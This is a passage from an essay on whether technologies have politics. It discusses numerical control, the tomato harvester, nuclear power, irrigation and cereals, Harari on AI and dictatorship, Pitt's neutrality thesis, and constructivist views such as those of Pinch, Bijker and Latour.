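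Boustan and colleagues counted jobs, which gives little evidence about who set the pace of work. But they also found no effect on the mix of large and small manufacturing plants, which bears on the claim that the technology favoured large firms. This may be partly because the design changed. Japanese manufacturers had left out the expensive sensors that American machines used to check the position of the cutting tool. The Japanese machines were at first too imprecise for aircraft, but they were much cheaper and good enough for other industries.

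### The tomato harvester

Researchers at the University of California began work on a mechanical tomato harvester in the late 1940s. The machine cuts the plants as it moves along a row and shakes the fruit loose, and later models also sort the tomatoes electronically. Ordinary tomatoes could not survive this handling, so the researchers bred tougher but less tasty varieties. Winner reports that the machine cut the cost of harvesting by about $5 to $7 a ton. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Total production rose substantially over the same period, so the average grower was producing more than six times as much as before. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

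Nobody appears to have planned this. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers of the machine and the tomato had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner thinks such cases matter more than deliberate plots. In his view, public agricultural research had served large agricultural businesses for decades, so scientists could produce another benefit for them by doing their usual work well.

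The machine's price probably accounts for much of the concentration. Each harvester cost more than $50,000. A grower who harvested 2,000 tons of tomatoes with one over its lifetime would pay $25 a ton for the machine alone, several times what it saved. At 50,000 tons, the cost would fall to $1 a ton. Small growers could not compete unless they shared a machine, which would have been awkward because neighbouring fields tend to ripen at the same time.

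Labour policy is another possible cause. From 1942, the bracero programme admitted Mexican farmworkers to the United States on temporary contracts, and Californian growers relied on them for picking. The programme ended in 1964, just as growers were deciding whether to buy harvesters. Some of the 32,000 jobs might have disappeared even without the machine, because growers would have had to pay more for pickers or plant fewer tomatoes. But the end of the programme doesn't explain why so few growers survived. Large and small growers both lost pickers, and only the large ones could easily replace them with a $50,000 machine.

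A legal-aid organisation, California Rural Legal Assistance, sued the university on behalf of farmworkers and others. It argued that the university was spending public money on research that helped a few private businesses and harmed farmworkers, small farmers and consumers. The university replied that this reasoning would rule out all research with a practical use. In 1987 a trial judge ruled that the university had to consider small farmers' interests in some of its federally funded research, but an appeal court overturned the ruling in 1989. The courts ruled on what research-funding law required, so the university's victory does not show that the harvester was harmless.

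### Bias that nobody intended

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. Their classification of bias helps with cases like this. It distinguishes three kinds by source, as *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) summarises it.

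- Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters the system with its makers or their clients. Noble describes engineers who regarded a machinist's judgement mainly as a source of error, and who designed numerical control to do without it.
- Technical bias comes from the way the system is built. Suppose a program lists job applicants alphabetically but its screen shows only the first fifty. Applicants called Young will lose out to applicants called Adams, though nobody prefers people called Adams.
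- Emergent bias appears when people use the system. APT suited the aircraft companies for which MIT designed it, and it put small workshops at a disadvantage once it became the standard for the whole industry.

Only the first kind depends on anyone's attitudes, and even then the designer may be unaware of them. A critic using this classification can therefore fault a design without accusing anyone of a plot. But the critic must still judge what is unfair, and people will disagree about that. A machinist and a factory owner may agree that numerical control moved decisions into the office and still disagree about whether it wronged anyone.

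### Adoption, design and ownership

Winner distinguishes the decision to adopt a technology from the choice of its features. McCormick's power over his moulders came from a decision to adopt. The growers' gains from the harvester also depended heavily on who owned the machine and kept the money it saved. Without any change to the machine, a growers' cooperative could have owned the harvesters and shared the savings among small farms, or the state could have taxed the savings to support the displaced pickers.

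To test whether the design matters too, a researcher can vary it while keeping the machine's function and the people and rules around it the same, and see whether the distribution of power changes. Keeping the function the same means comparing machines that make the same parts to the same standard at a similar cost. Otherwise a critic might blame the design for a difference that came from the work.

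Noble reports a 1968 study of automated machine tools in Britain by Erik Christiansen, who found six machines for boring precise holes that used record-playback. Machinists kept both their old pay scale and control of the whole job only where companies used record-playback or a simple plugboard that the machinist set up. Noble's theory predicts this result, but there were few such machines, and companies that already trusted their machinists may have been more likely to buy them.

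Hirsch-Kreinsen (2004), in *Nationale Entwicklungspfade der Fertigungstechnik*, compared whole countries, drawing on more than thirty interviews with early experts in numerical control. Into the 1970s, American controls generally gave operators no way to program at the machine. After that they allowed at most very limited corrections, until American manufacturers developed controls that offered more during the 1980s. West German engineers began with simpler controls and let operators enter or change parts of the program from early on. By the mid-1970s they were successfully selling machines that skilled workers could program on the spot. Hirsch-Kreinsen regards the two approaches as functionally equivalent, so engineers could automate the same kind of work with or without moving planning out of the workshop.

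He also concludes that managers' desire for control explains much less than Noble thought. West German manufacturers sold to many small and medium-sized engineering firms, which made varied parts and could hire well-trained workers. American developers worked for the military and for large factories with less skilled staff. But West German aircraft and arms factories used American systems or copies of them, although they drew on the same skilled workforce as the rest of the country. The parts a factory made seem to have strongly influenced which design it chose. The comparison shows that real alternatives existed, but not how much power either design gave workers, because West German machinists had more skill and more say to begin with.

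Noble also describes the reverse comparison, in which different workforces used similar machines. In the late 1970s, General Electric's plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, Norway, had similar numbers of employees, made similar products and used the same types of computerised machine tool. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs, and the company often locked the controls. At Kongsberg, operators routinely rewrote programs to suit themselves, and a programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best". The Norwegian union was powerful. It had hired its own computer scientists in 1971 and had a shop steward whose job was to examine every new system.

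So factories with the same type of machine can divide power very differently, depending on the strength of the union and the rules of the factory. This is strong evidence for the view that users matter more than design. But the operators at Kongsberg could edit their programs only because the new machines stored them in a computer at the machine. Earlier machines read a punched tape that nobody could edit this way. The Norwegian union evidently thought that design mattered too, since its steward checked new systems for features that would let managers measure each worker's performance.

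Applying the test to the tomato harvester would require a smaller, cheaper machine that picked the same tomatoes at a similar cost per ton. If small growers with such a machine had stayed in business, then the size and price of the university's design caused much of the concentration. If they had gone out of business anyway, the possible causes to examine would be credit, land prices and the terms that canneries offered.

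## Technologies said to require a particular kind of rule

Some technologies are said to be inherently political, meaning that they bring a particular form of authority with them. If so, engineers could not avoid that authority by changing the design, whereas asking if a smaller tomato harvester would have saved small growers assumes that engineers could have built one. Winner found that people who claimed a technology was inherently political were often unclear about what they meant, and he drew two distinctions to sort out their claims.

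One of Winner's distinctions is between technologies that require a social arrangement and technologies that are strongly compatible with one. A technology requires an arrangement if it could not work effectively without that arrangement. Winner means practical necessity, in the way that a car requires wheels, even though a car without them is logically possible. A technology is strongly compatible with an arrangement if it suits that arrangement particularly well but could also work under others.

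The other distinction is between internal conditions, which apply to the people who operate the system, such as mill workers and their overseers, and external conditions, which apply to the society around it, such as whether the country holds free elections. Someone can believe that an airliner needs a captain without believing that a country with airliners needs an authoritarian government.

Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of claim.

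| | Inside the system | In the surrounding society |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | An atom bomb needs a strict chain of command | A country can rely safely on nuclear power only under totalitarian rule |
| **Strongly compatible** | Large industrial systems run well under central, hierarchical management | Solar power suits a democratic and egalitarian society |

A claim that a technology requires a particular arrangement can be refuted by one factory or country that ran the technology well for years under a different one. A claim of compatibility is harder to refute because it can survive many exceptions. To test it, a researcher has to compare many cases and see which arrangement tends to accompany the technology.

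### Ships, mills and railways

Plato argued in the *Republic* that a large ship at sea needs one captain and an obedient crew, and that governing a state is much the same kind of work. His claim about ships describes an internal requirement, but he reached his conclusion about states by analogy. The analogy is weak because citizens disagree about what the state should aim for, while a crew normally agrees on which port to sail for.

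Even ships do not always require command. Winner points out that a ship tied up at a dock needs only a caretaker, so the need for command comes from the dangers of the voyage and not from the ship itself. Sailors can also choose the captain they obey. Pirate crews in the early eighteenth century elected their captains and sometimes voted them out, though they obeyed them during a chase or a fight.

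Friedrich Engels argued from the machinery directly rather than by analogy. His 1872 essay *On Authority*, a reply to anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether, defines authority as "the imposition of another will upon ours". Engels asked them to suppose that a revolution had succeeded and the workers owned the mills. Cotton would still pass through several operations in different rooms, and the steam engine would still set the pace. The workers would therefore have to keep common hours and accept the decisions of whoever coordinated the work, or production would stop. In this sense, he thought, a big factory's machinery was more despotic than any small employer had ever been.

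Engels argues that cotton mills and railways both require authority, but his case is much stronger for railways. Ignoring authority on a railway causes collisions, while in a mill it reduces output, which the owners might accept in exchange for freer working days.

His conclusion is also milder than his language. In the 1914 English translation, *The Principle of Authority*, he writes that a railway needs a dominating will to settle subordinate questions, but that it is "immaterial" whether the will is that of a delegate or of an elected committee carrying out the majority's decisions. A cooperative whose members elected and could dismiss the traffic controllers would meet his requirement. So his argument counts against rejecting all binding decisions, but it does not show that a railway or a mill needs a boss the workers cannot remove. Since politics in Winner's sense is about who holds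 power over whom, most of the political question remains open.

Karl Marx, Engels's collaborator, had been more hopeful about machinery. In the first volume of *Capital*, he argued that modern industry removes the technical reason for tying each worker to one small operation for life. He thought factories still did this because capitalists owned them. Winner sees a conflict between the two men's views and considers it a serious problem for socialists, who need to know whether new owners could run the same factories without the old hierarchy.

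Marx and Engels differ partly in emphasis. Marx was writing about lifelong specialisation and Engels about coordination during the working day, and a worker could change jobs every month while keeping to the timetable in each. But they also disagree about how much would change after a revolution. Noble's comparison of the factories at Lynn and Kongsberg, where similar machines left operators with very different powers, supports Marx.

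The business historian Alfred Chandler made a claim similar to Engels's, but about whole companies. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), he argued that railways could not move goods and passengers safely and regularly over long distances without a hierarchy of salaried managers, some supervising the work in each area and others above them coordinating it. He made similar arguments about electricity, chemicals and other industries. As Winner explains, Chandler counts a hierarchy as necessary even if a company needs it only to be efficient. Large, fast plants such as oil refineries produce much more cheaply than small ones, and Chandler thought companies could not get those savings without a managerial hierarchy.

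Chandler had impressive evidence that small family firms could not do the job. But comparing them with managerial hierarchies gives little evidence of how a railway would run if its employees elected its senior managers. Winner mentions two possible counterexamples, Swedish car plants where teams organised their own assembly work and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia, but doesn't decide whether either disproves the claim. Swedish teams made many decisions that supervisors made elsewhere, but senior managers still ran the company. Yugoslav workers elected councils with formal authority over their enterprise, but a director still handled its daily business. Both cases suggest that large factories can do without much of the usual hierarchy, but not that they can do without managers.

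Yugoslavia was also a one-party state, so its factories were, at least formally, more democratic than its government. Americans, by contrast, had long accepted that their factories were less democratic than their government. The way a workplace is run can evidently differ from the politics outside it for decades. Winner still doubted that people could keep the two completely separate. He cited a study of American business leaders who were impatient with "one man, one vote" and saw the corporation as a model for government, but he called such findings far from conclusive.

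In all these cases, an arrangement is necessary only for a certain goal, such as avoiding crashes or keeping costs down. Winner therefore thinks that evidence alone cannot settle the matter, and that people must also weigh the goal against other moral claims, such as a worker's right to take part in decisions. He worried that people were giving this up and ending arguments about liberty or equality with the reply "that's no way to run a railroad". A study of single devices could easily miss a change like this in how people reason. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) similarly complain in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that philosophers of technology have focused too much on separate artefacts and their immediate social effects.

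### Bombs, reactors and solar panels

Winner's clearest example of an inherently political technology is the atom bomb. He argues that because the bomb is so lethal, any kind of government that owns one must put it under a centralised and rigid chain of command, closed to anything that could make its workings unpredictable.

A nuclear bomb would explode without a chain of command, but its owners need one to prevent accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Counterexamples are hard to find, since no nuclear-armed state lets the crews who handle its weapons vote on whether to fire them. But states still have some choice about who can order a launch. In the United States the president alone can do so, and requiring a second official to agree would not mean changing the weapons.

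A country can have nuclear weapons without an authoritarian government. Nuclear-armed countries include the United States, Britain, France and India, which hold competitive elections, as well as China and North Korea, which do not. Winner accepted this, but he worried that the secrecy and obedience surrounding the bomb might spread into the rest of political life, and he thought democracies would have to work to prevent it.

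Others made the stronger, external claim about nuclear power. The environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote in 1977 that safe reliance on it as the main source of energy "may be possible only in a totalitarian state". France is a counterexample. It has produced most of its electricity in nuclear reactors since the 1980s and still changes its governments by election. The French state did plan its reactors centrally and give the public little say, which may well be typical of the technology, but a centralised energy policy is far from totalitarianism.

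Nuclear reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. Operators can separate it from used fuel and burn it again, but a thief could use it for a weapon. In a 1975 Harvard law journal article on plutonium and civil liberties, Russell Ayres argued that as more plutonium came into use, governments would face pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on them. If somebody stole some, he wrote, the case for "literally turning the country upside down to get it back would be overwhelming." Winner writes that ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers might then face background checks, secret surveillance, wiretapping, informers and even martial law.

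Ayres predicted pressure, so his claim lies somewhere between compatibility and requirement. He expected the pressure to become irresistible only once the danger was real. This describes well how practical necessity can grow, because the state has no need to guard plutonium until somebody decides to separate it. Winner thought supporters of nuclear power who hoped redesigned reactors would remove its social dangers were "dead wrong".

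The United States suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, so the prediction was never tested there. France has separated plutonium and used it in some of its reactors for decades, under heavy guard but without martial law. This shows that a democracy can use plutonium fuel in normal times, but not how it would behave after a large theft, which was Ayres's most alarming scenario. The fuel has also proved less necessary than people expected in the 1970s, when many thought uranium would soon run short, and most reactors still run on fresh uranium.

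Advocates of solar power, by contrast, argued that building solar equipment in many small, scattered units makes more sense than building large central plants, and that communities can understand and control such equipment themselves. Solar power would therefore suit a democratic society, though it would not require one. Winner was sceptical and expected the social effects to depend on how people arranged the hardware and the institutions around it.

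He was right that the hardware could take other forms. Energy companies now build solar farms that cover many square kilometres and feed national grids, and China, a one-party state, has installed more solar capacity than any other country. These examples show that cheap solar panels are useful to central governments too, but they are consistent with the advocates' claim, which was only that solar power helps local self-government where people want it. To find out whether solar panels favour democracy overall, someone would have to compare many places with different amounts of local solar power, and allow for the possibility that democratic communities are keener to install it.

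### Irrigation and grain

The historian Karl Wittfogel argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that large irrigation systems needed strong central leadership to build and maintain them, and that control of the water then let the leaders become despots. Anthropologists and historians have mostly rejected his theory. States existed in many places centuries before large-scale irrigation, so irrigation cannot have created them, but it could still have made existing states more autocratic.

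Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, were apparently the first to test this statistically. They used soil, sunlight, temperature and rainfall to estimate how much irrigation could raise crop yields in each place. Their main measure was the share of a country's farmland where irrigation could more than double the yield. They compared countries by this potential rather than by their number of canals because a strong autocrat may find it easier to build canals. Rulers cannot change the climate, so autocrats' building programmes cannot explain a link between irrigation potential and autocracy.

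Bentzen and colleagues measured democracy on an index from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Across 160 countries, those where all the farmland had high irrigation potential scored almost ten points lower on average than those where none did. Much of this gap reflected differences between continents. After adjusting for those, the researchers found a gap of about six points, comparable to the distance between a solid democracy and a regime with only some democratic features.

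Other adjustments weakened the result. Adjusting for the share of Muslims in each population reduced the gap to under four points and left it only marginally significant. That adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since many Muslim countries are dry and have long depended on irrigation. The gap was also much smaller among former colonies than among countries Europeans never colonised. Within countries, people in regions with high irrigation potential viewed democracy less favourably, but the difference was less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

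Bentzen and colleagues think the link between irrigation and autocracy is historical, and do not think that irrigation makes countries autocratic now. They say it is implausible that Sweden would turn autocratic overnight if its climate became like Egypt's. The published version, *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), argues that landed elites in dry regions could monopolise water and farmland, and so became strong enough to resist democracy later. Consistent with this, land ownership is more unequal where agriculture has depended on irrigation.

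This explanation depends on landowners opposing democracy, which they do not always do. *Landowners and Democracy* notes that Britain became democratic despite a powerful landowning class, and eventually with its support, and that landed elites in Colombia, Pakistan, Thailand and Venezuela have backed moves towards democracy. New technology can also change what landowners want. Samuels and Thomson argue in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* that farm machinery reduces the demand for labour, and with it landowners' need to keep political control over workers. If they are right, mechanisation can weaken a link between farming and autocracy that irrigation helped to create.

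The other technique is growing grain. According to the usual theory, farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed the first rulers, soldiers and officials. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that the kind of crop mattered more than the quantity. Farmers harvest cereals in a short season and must store them for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain away. Cassava, a starchy root, would be difficult to tax because farmers can leave it in the ground until they want it, and it rots soon after they dig it up.

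Mayshar and colleagues used a database of 1,248 societies, most of which ethnographers described in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, before industry changed them much. The database ranks political hierarchy on five levels, from societies with no authority above the local community to large states. Societies that relied on cereals ranked 0.7 of a level higher on average. Rulers might have forced farmers to grow cereals, so the researchers then looked only at the variation in crops that climate could explain, based on how many more calories cereals would yield than roots and tubers. By this method, growing cereals raised a society by more than one level, roughly from a large chiefdom to a state. The overall productivity of the land made no clear difference.

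Societies that grow different crops may differ in other ways too, so the researchers also studied a change over time. After Columbus reached the Americas, maize, potatoes, sweet potatoes and cassava spread from there to the rest of the world, and wheat, rice and other cereals spread to the Americas. This changed the advantage of cereals by different amounts in different places. The researchers followed the territories of 151 modern countries from 1000 to 1950. Where the advantage of cereals increased by one standard deviation (a typical difference between places), hierarchy rose by 0.19 on a scale from 0, for no authority above the tribe, to 1, for a state. The effect was about a third smaller when they left out periods of colonial rule.

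Mayshar and colleagues say that none of their tests is conclusive, and that the data do not show why cereals had this effect. Stored grain might have encouraged trade, or communities might have needed leaders to manage shared granaries. Their direct evidence on taxes covers only 56 societies. But several tests with different weaknesses support the same general result, which makes it more believable than any one test would.

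Cereals also seem to be linked more to whether a state exists than to what kind of state it is. Denmark and ancient Egypt both depended on grain. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo have argued that grain farming helped democracy, because small farms could grow cereals nearly as efficiently as large ones, which spread property more evenly. The two claims are compatible, since a crop could help rulers collect taxes and later help independent farmers demand a say in how rulers spent the money.

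### Why a correlation does not show a requirement

Irrigation does not appear to require autocracy. If it did, every country that irrigated most of its farmland would be autocratic or soon become so, but an average difference of six points allows for many exceptions. Before any adjustments, irrigation potential accounted for only about 23 per cent of the variation in democracy between countries. Farmers in the western United States irrigate huge areas under elected governments. Some communities also run their irrigation systems without any central authority, although Bentzen and colleagues think such arrangements tend to be short-lived.

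The timing also counts against a technical requirement. Such a requirement applies while people use the technology, so a country's present canals and pumps should matter more than its ancient ones. But after adjusting for continent, the economists found no clear relation between democracy and the area equipped for irrigation in 2000. They suggest that modern pumps let independent farmers reach water that only a rich landlord or a ruler could once supply. Rich countries can also afford more irrigation and are more often democratic, which could hide a harmful effect of irrigation on democracy. Either way, it seems that the old technique favoured certain people, who then used their power to protect their position long after the technique had changed.

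Winner raised the same problem in general terms. When a technology and a form of rule appear together, the cause may be an unchangeable property of the technology. Or a ruling class may have imposed the pattern for its own purposes, in which case other people could run the same equipment differently. Researchers cannot tell which from the correlation alone. They need cases in which somebody seriously tried another arrangement, and these are rare where one arrangement has long been dominant.

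### AI and central rule

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argues that artificial intelligence may favor dictatorship over democracy. He describes both as systems for processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. In the twentieth century nobody could process so much information centrally, which he thinks is one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. Machine learning could reverse the advantage, because it works better with more data. A government that forced a billion people to share their medical records and DNA would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial records on a million.

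This is a claim of external compatibility, like the one about solar power and democracy, except that it links AI with dictatorship. Harari writes about how a country is governed, not how engineers organise a data centre, and he writes that AI "might" make central systems more efficient. He also allows that other inventions could spread information and power more widely, and he gives advice that would be pointless if AI required dictatorship. Democracy Digest's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* quotes his advice to stop too much data from collecting in too few hands and to keep distributed processing more efficient than centralised processing.

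The best reply is that pooled data can be valuable, but a country doesn't need a dictator to pool it. A democracy can keep national health records under a law that limits their use and lets courts punish abuse. Private companies in democracies already hold data on billions of people. An autocracy has the added power to compel everyone to take part, but the value of that power depends on the task. A random sample of a million people is enough to estimate the share of a population with a common disease to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so a billion records would add very little. For a genetic variant that one person in a million carries, a million records would include about one case, while a billion would include about a thousand. Autocracies may also get worse data on the questions that matter most to them, because frightened people hide what they think.

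Harari has a stronger case on surveillance, whose purpose is compulsion. A government can use facial recognition against protesters, for example. But his most detailed example is Israel, which has competitive elections. He describes how it monitors the calls, posts and journeys of Palestinians in the occupied West Bank, and says that this lets surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million people. So an elected government can use these tools against people who have no vote in its elections, which suggests that the tools strengthen whoever controls them, under elected and unelected governments alike.

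The same example shows that having a lot of data does not guarantee good decisions. Harari reports that in October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the caption "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him. They released him once they realised the mistake, but the post was still removed.

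## The reply that tools are neutral and users decide

One form of the neutrality thesis holds that if surveillance tools strengthen whoever controls them, then only the owners have politics, not the tools. This contradicts the second premise of the argument for built-in politics, that an effect is due to the design and not only to the users. Some sociologists dispute the same premise for a different reason. They argue that nobody can trace a technology's effects to its design, because different groups interpret the technology differently and disagree about what its effects are.

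### Pitt's challenge

Philosophers seldom argue for neutrality explicitly. Heyndels names one clear exception, the American philosopher Joseph Pitt, who defended it in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act, so values in this sense belong to people.

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller summarizes the rest of Pitt's case. Pitt argues that if an artefact contained a value in any interesting sense, people could identify that value by examining the artefact, and they cannot. He concludes that artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in the trivial sense that people made value-laden decisions while producing them, as they do in everything else.

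Pitt illustrates this with Moses's bridges. A blueprint gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on it marks one number as a value and the other as engineering. In the finished structure he sees bricks and stones, and he asks, "But where are the values—do they have colors?" He adds that people read the same object differently. For example, a university stadium may mean prestige to the president and a career to the players. Results can also contradict the supposed value. If low bridges had led manufacturers to sell lower, cheaper buses, the bridges might have helped the people Moses is accused of excluding.

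Miller objects that Pitt's definition of a value decides the question in advance, since no bridge can endorse anything. He prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He also thinks Pitt expects too much from simply looking at an object. Physicists inferred electrons from experiments and theory without seeing them, and a critic can likewise infer a value by asking why an object has a certain feature. Under Miller's proposed rule, an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other good reason.

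His most convincing example, taken from the philosopher Eric Katz, is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces, to burn bodies faster, and they did not keep each person's ashes separate, because there would be no mourners to receive them. It is hard to describe these furnaces as neutral equipment that was misused.

Few artefacts satisfy the rule so clearly. Miller believes that cities put dividers on benches to stop homeless people from sleeping there, but a divider can also help an old person stand up. He treats Winner's story about the bridges as true for the sake of argument, but cost and scenery could reasonably explain at least part of why the bridges are low, so they probably fail the rule. Failing it doesn't make them neutral, because Miller offers the rule as only one way to show that an artefact carries a value.

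### Designed purposes and easy actions

Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue in *Can technology embody values?* that an artefact embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and the features they gave it can do so. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design it to prevent floods and it can prevent them. A kitchen knife may help keep a family healthy or kill someone, but its function is only to cut. A pacemaker that doesn't work embodies no concern for health, even if its designer meant it to.

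They also separate the value designers intend, the value the artefact embodies and the value people realise by using it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research articles, reports a significant gap between the three in AI systems. For example, developers may add explanations to help people judge a system, but the explanations may instead lead people to trust it without good reason.

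Relying on intentions causes problems. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) takes several objections from the philosopher Michael Klenk. Two makers could produce physically identical objects for different purposes, and the objects would then embody different values. Nobody can change the purpose an object was made for, so its value could disappear but never change, even though people constantly find new uses for old things. Applied to politics, this approach would also miss the unplanned cases that Winner thought most important. Nobody designed the tomato harvester to ruin small growers or city buses to exclude disabled people.

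Klenk's alternative uses affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal. A chair affords sitting to an adult, even when nobody is sitting on it, but not to a newborn baby. Klenk argues that an artefact carries a value if it makes possible an action that people have reason to welcome or oppose, whatever its designer intended.

This includes unplanned effects, but it is far too broad, because a determined enough person could kill someone with a spoon. Tollon therefore grades affordances by force, from those that invite an action to those that demand it. Jenny Davis, whose work Longo and Coeckelbergh describe, has a finer scale on which an artefact can demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. On this scale, a low bridge allows cars but refuses tall buses.

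Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, leave open where values reside. They point out that technology affects both which states of affairs people can reach and which they are likely to pursue. No technology of any scale is therefore neutral in the sense of leaving the balance of possible outcomes unchanged. Pitt could accept this without changing his mind, since it is a claim about effects, not about values inside objects. It is also a low bar for calling something political, because a faster-drying paint changes the balance of outcomes too. But an effect on outcomes is what the second premise requires, provided that it comes from the design.

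### A gun, a speed bump and a kitchen knife

The four approaches give different answers about three familiar objects.

| | Only users have values | Designed purpose counts | What the object makes easy counts | Any large change in outcomes counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gun** | Neutral | A combat rifle carries the purpose of killing; a target pistol does not | Makes killing quick and possible from a distance | Not neutral where many people own one |
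| **Speed bump** | Neutral | Carries road safety, if it slows cars | Makes fast driving unpleasant | Not neutral |
| **Kitchen knife** | Neutral | Carries neither health nor murder | Makes cutting easy and stabbing possible | Not neutral, but mostly through cooking |

The speed bump is the hardest case for Pitt. "Machines don't make you do anything," he writes, and a driver can cross a bump at full speed and accept the damage. But if a council adds bumps without changing the speed limit, the same drivers slow down, including those who don't care about the children at the nearby school. The bumps also slow ambulances, although neither the council nor the crews want that. People's values cannot explain this effect, so at least some of it must come from the shape of the road.

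The kitchen knife is the best case for neutrality because it exerts so little pressure on anyone, but even its design makes some difference. In 2005 three British emergency doctors argued in the *British Medical Journal* that the government should ban long, pointed kitchen knives, because cooks hardly need the point and it makes stab wounds much more dangerous. If they were right, a blunt tip would reduce the harm a knife can do in a fight while leaving it about as useful for cooking.

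People disagree most about guns, and personal experience doesn't settle the matter. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like "a heavy broomstick". He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it.

A policy change in the Israeli army gives better evidence. In 2006 the army stopped letting many soldiers take their rifles home at weekends. The psychiatrist Gad Lubin and colleagues found that the soldiers' suicide rate then fell by about 40 per cent, mainly because fewer shot themselves at weekends. The soldiers could still have used other methods, so whether they killed themselves apparently depended on having a rifle at home as well as on their state of mind. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude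 every other cause, but most are less plausible because the fall came mainly at weekends.

This evidence, however, concerns whether people have guns, not which design they have. The same is true of the remark in *On Guns and other Devices* that a society where guns circulate freely "is a different place" from one that controls them strictly. Tollon does compare designs, arguing that an AK-47 invites lethal force more strongly than a small handgun because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible. Yet when American police record the type of gun used in a murder, it is usually a handgun, which is cheaper and easier to hide. How strongly a design invites an action evidently depends on where people carry it and what they want to do.

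Pitt also worries that people who blame machines are excusing themselves. Miller replies that manufacturers can use neutrality as an excuse just as easily, citing Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who claimed to have dealt only with technical matters. Blaming users need not reduce the blame on manufacturers, so a court can convict a murderer while a legislature changes the rules for gun makers.

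Pitt is right that a gun or a bridge does not endorse anything, but it does not follow that users alone decide what happens. A critic can say that a bridge obstructs people who travel by bus without calling the bridge prejudiced. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) takes a sensible middle position, that some technology may be neutral but technology is not necessarily so.

### The bicycle as two machines

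The sociological objection is subtler, because the people who make it agree that technologies are full of politics. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker illustrated it with the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, the standard bicycle of the 1870s. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Athletic young men liked its speed and the chance to show off their nerve. Many women and older men thought it dangerous because it threw people over its handlebars, and a woman in a long skirt could hardly ride it. Pinch and Bijker argued that the high-wheeler was in effect two artefacts, a manly machine and an unsafe one. Interpretive flexibility is this capacity of one artefact to mean and do different things for different groups.

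The groups also wanted different improvements. John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind being shaken, laughed at it until riders with air tyres began to beat them. The racers then accepted the tyre as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute "closure". By the late 1890s makers had settled on a low bicycle with two wheels of similar size, a chain and air tyres.

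This history supports the first premise, since it shows that several workable designs competed and that social groups helped to choose between them. It also makes the second premise harder to state, because anyone who describes what the high-wheeler did must say for whom. But the racers changed their minds about the tyre because they lost races to riders who used it, not because somebody told a better story about it. Their interest in speed explains which property of the tyre mattered to them, but the tyre itself affected how fast they rode.

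Steve Woolgar went further in a 1991 essay, which Joerges quotes. He complained that stories such as Winner's rest on a definitive account of what a technology did, even though people dispute both the outcome and how much of it was due to the technology rather than to social factors. He wanted researchers to treat such accounts as "contingent and contestable versions" of what a technology can do, and to study how people arrive at them.

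This is excellent advice, as the 1999 dispute over Moses's bridges shows. But it can be stretched into the claim that there is nothing to check except further accounts. In 1992 Steve Woolgar and Keith Grint applied their approach to guns. They were replying to the computer scientist Rob Kling, who had observed that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with roses than with bullets. Woolgar and Grint argued that we know even what a gun can do only through people's descriptions of it.

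Joerges uses the example of a wall to tease both sides. Winner's supporters can say that anyone who denies the power of walls will come away with a bleeding head. A constructivist, who thinks people's interpretations make a technology what it is, can ask what counts as a wall and whether the person has a tank. Joerges still thinks Woolgar and his followers neglect physical things and discuss texts about bridges instead of bridges. He seems right, because what a wall can stop depends on whether someone has a tank, not on how anyone describes the wall. If all accounts were equally contestable, Joerges could not have corrected the bridge story, and Woolgar would have no grounds for calling Winner's version too definitive.

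### Latour's door-closer

The French sociologist Bruno Latour took a middle position. In a 1988 article, he considered the automatic door-closer, a spring or piston that shuts a door after each visitor. With one installed, a building doesn't have to employ a porter, but visitors have to push against it. Latour wrote that such doors discriminate against very small and very old people, and against people carrying packages, who in modern society are usually working-class or lower-middle-class employees.

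Latour's statement resembles Winner's view, but he meant something different by it. As Joerges explains, Latour thought that the power of things lies in their connections with other things and people, so one has to know what a device is connected to in order to predict what it will do. A door-closer would obstruct even a millionaire who was carrying boxes, and a low bridge stops luxury coaches as well as city buses.

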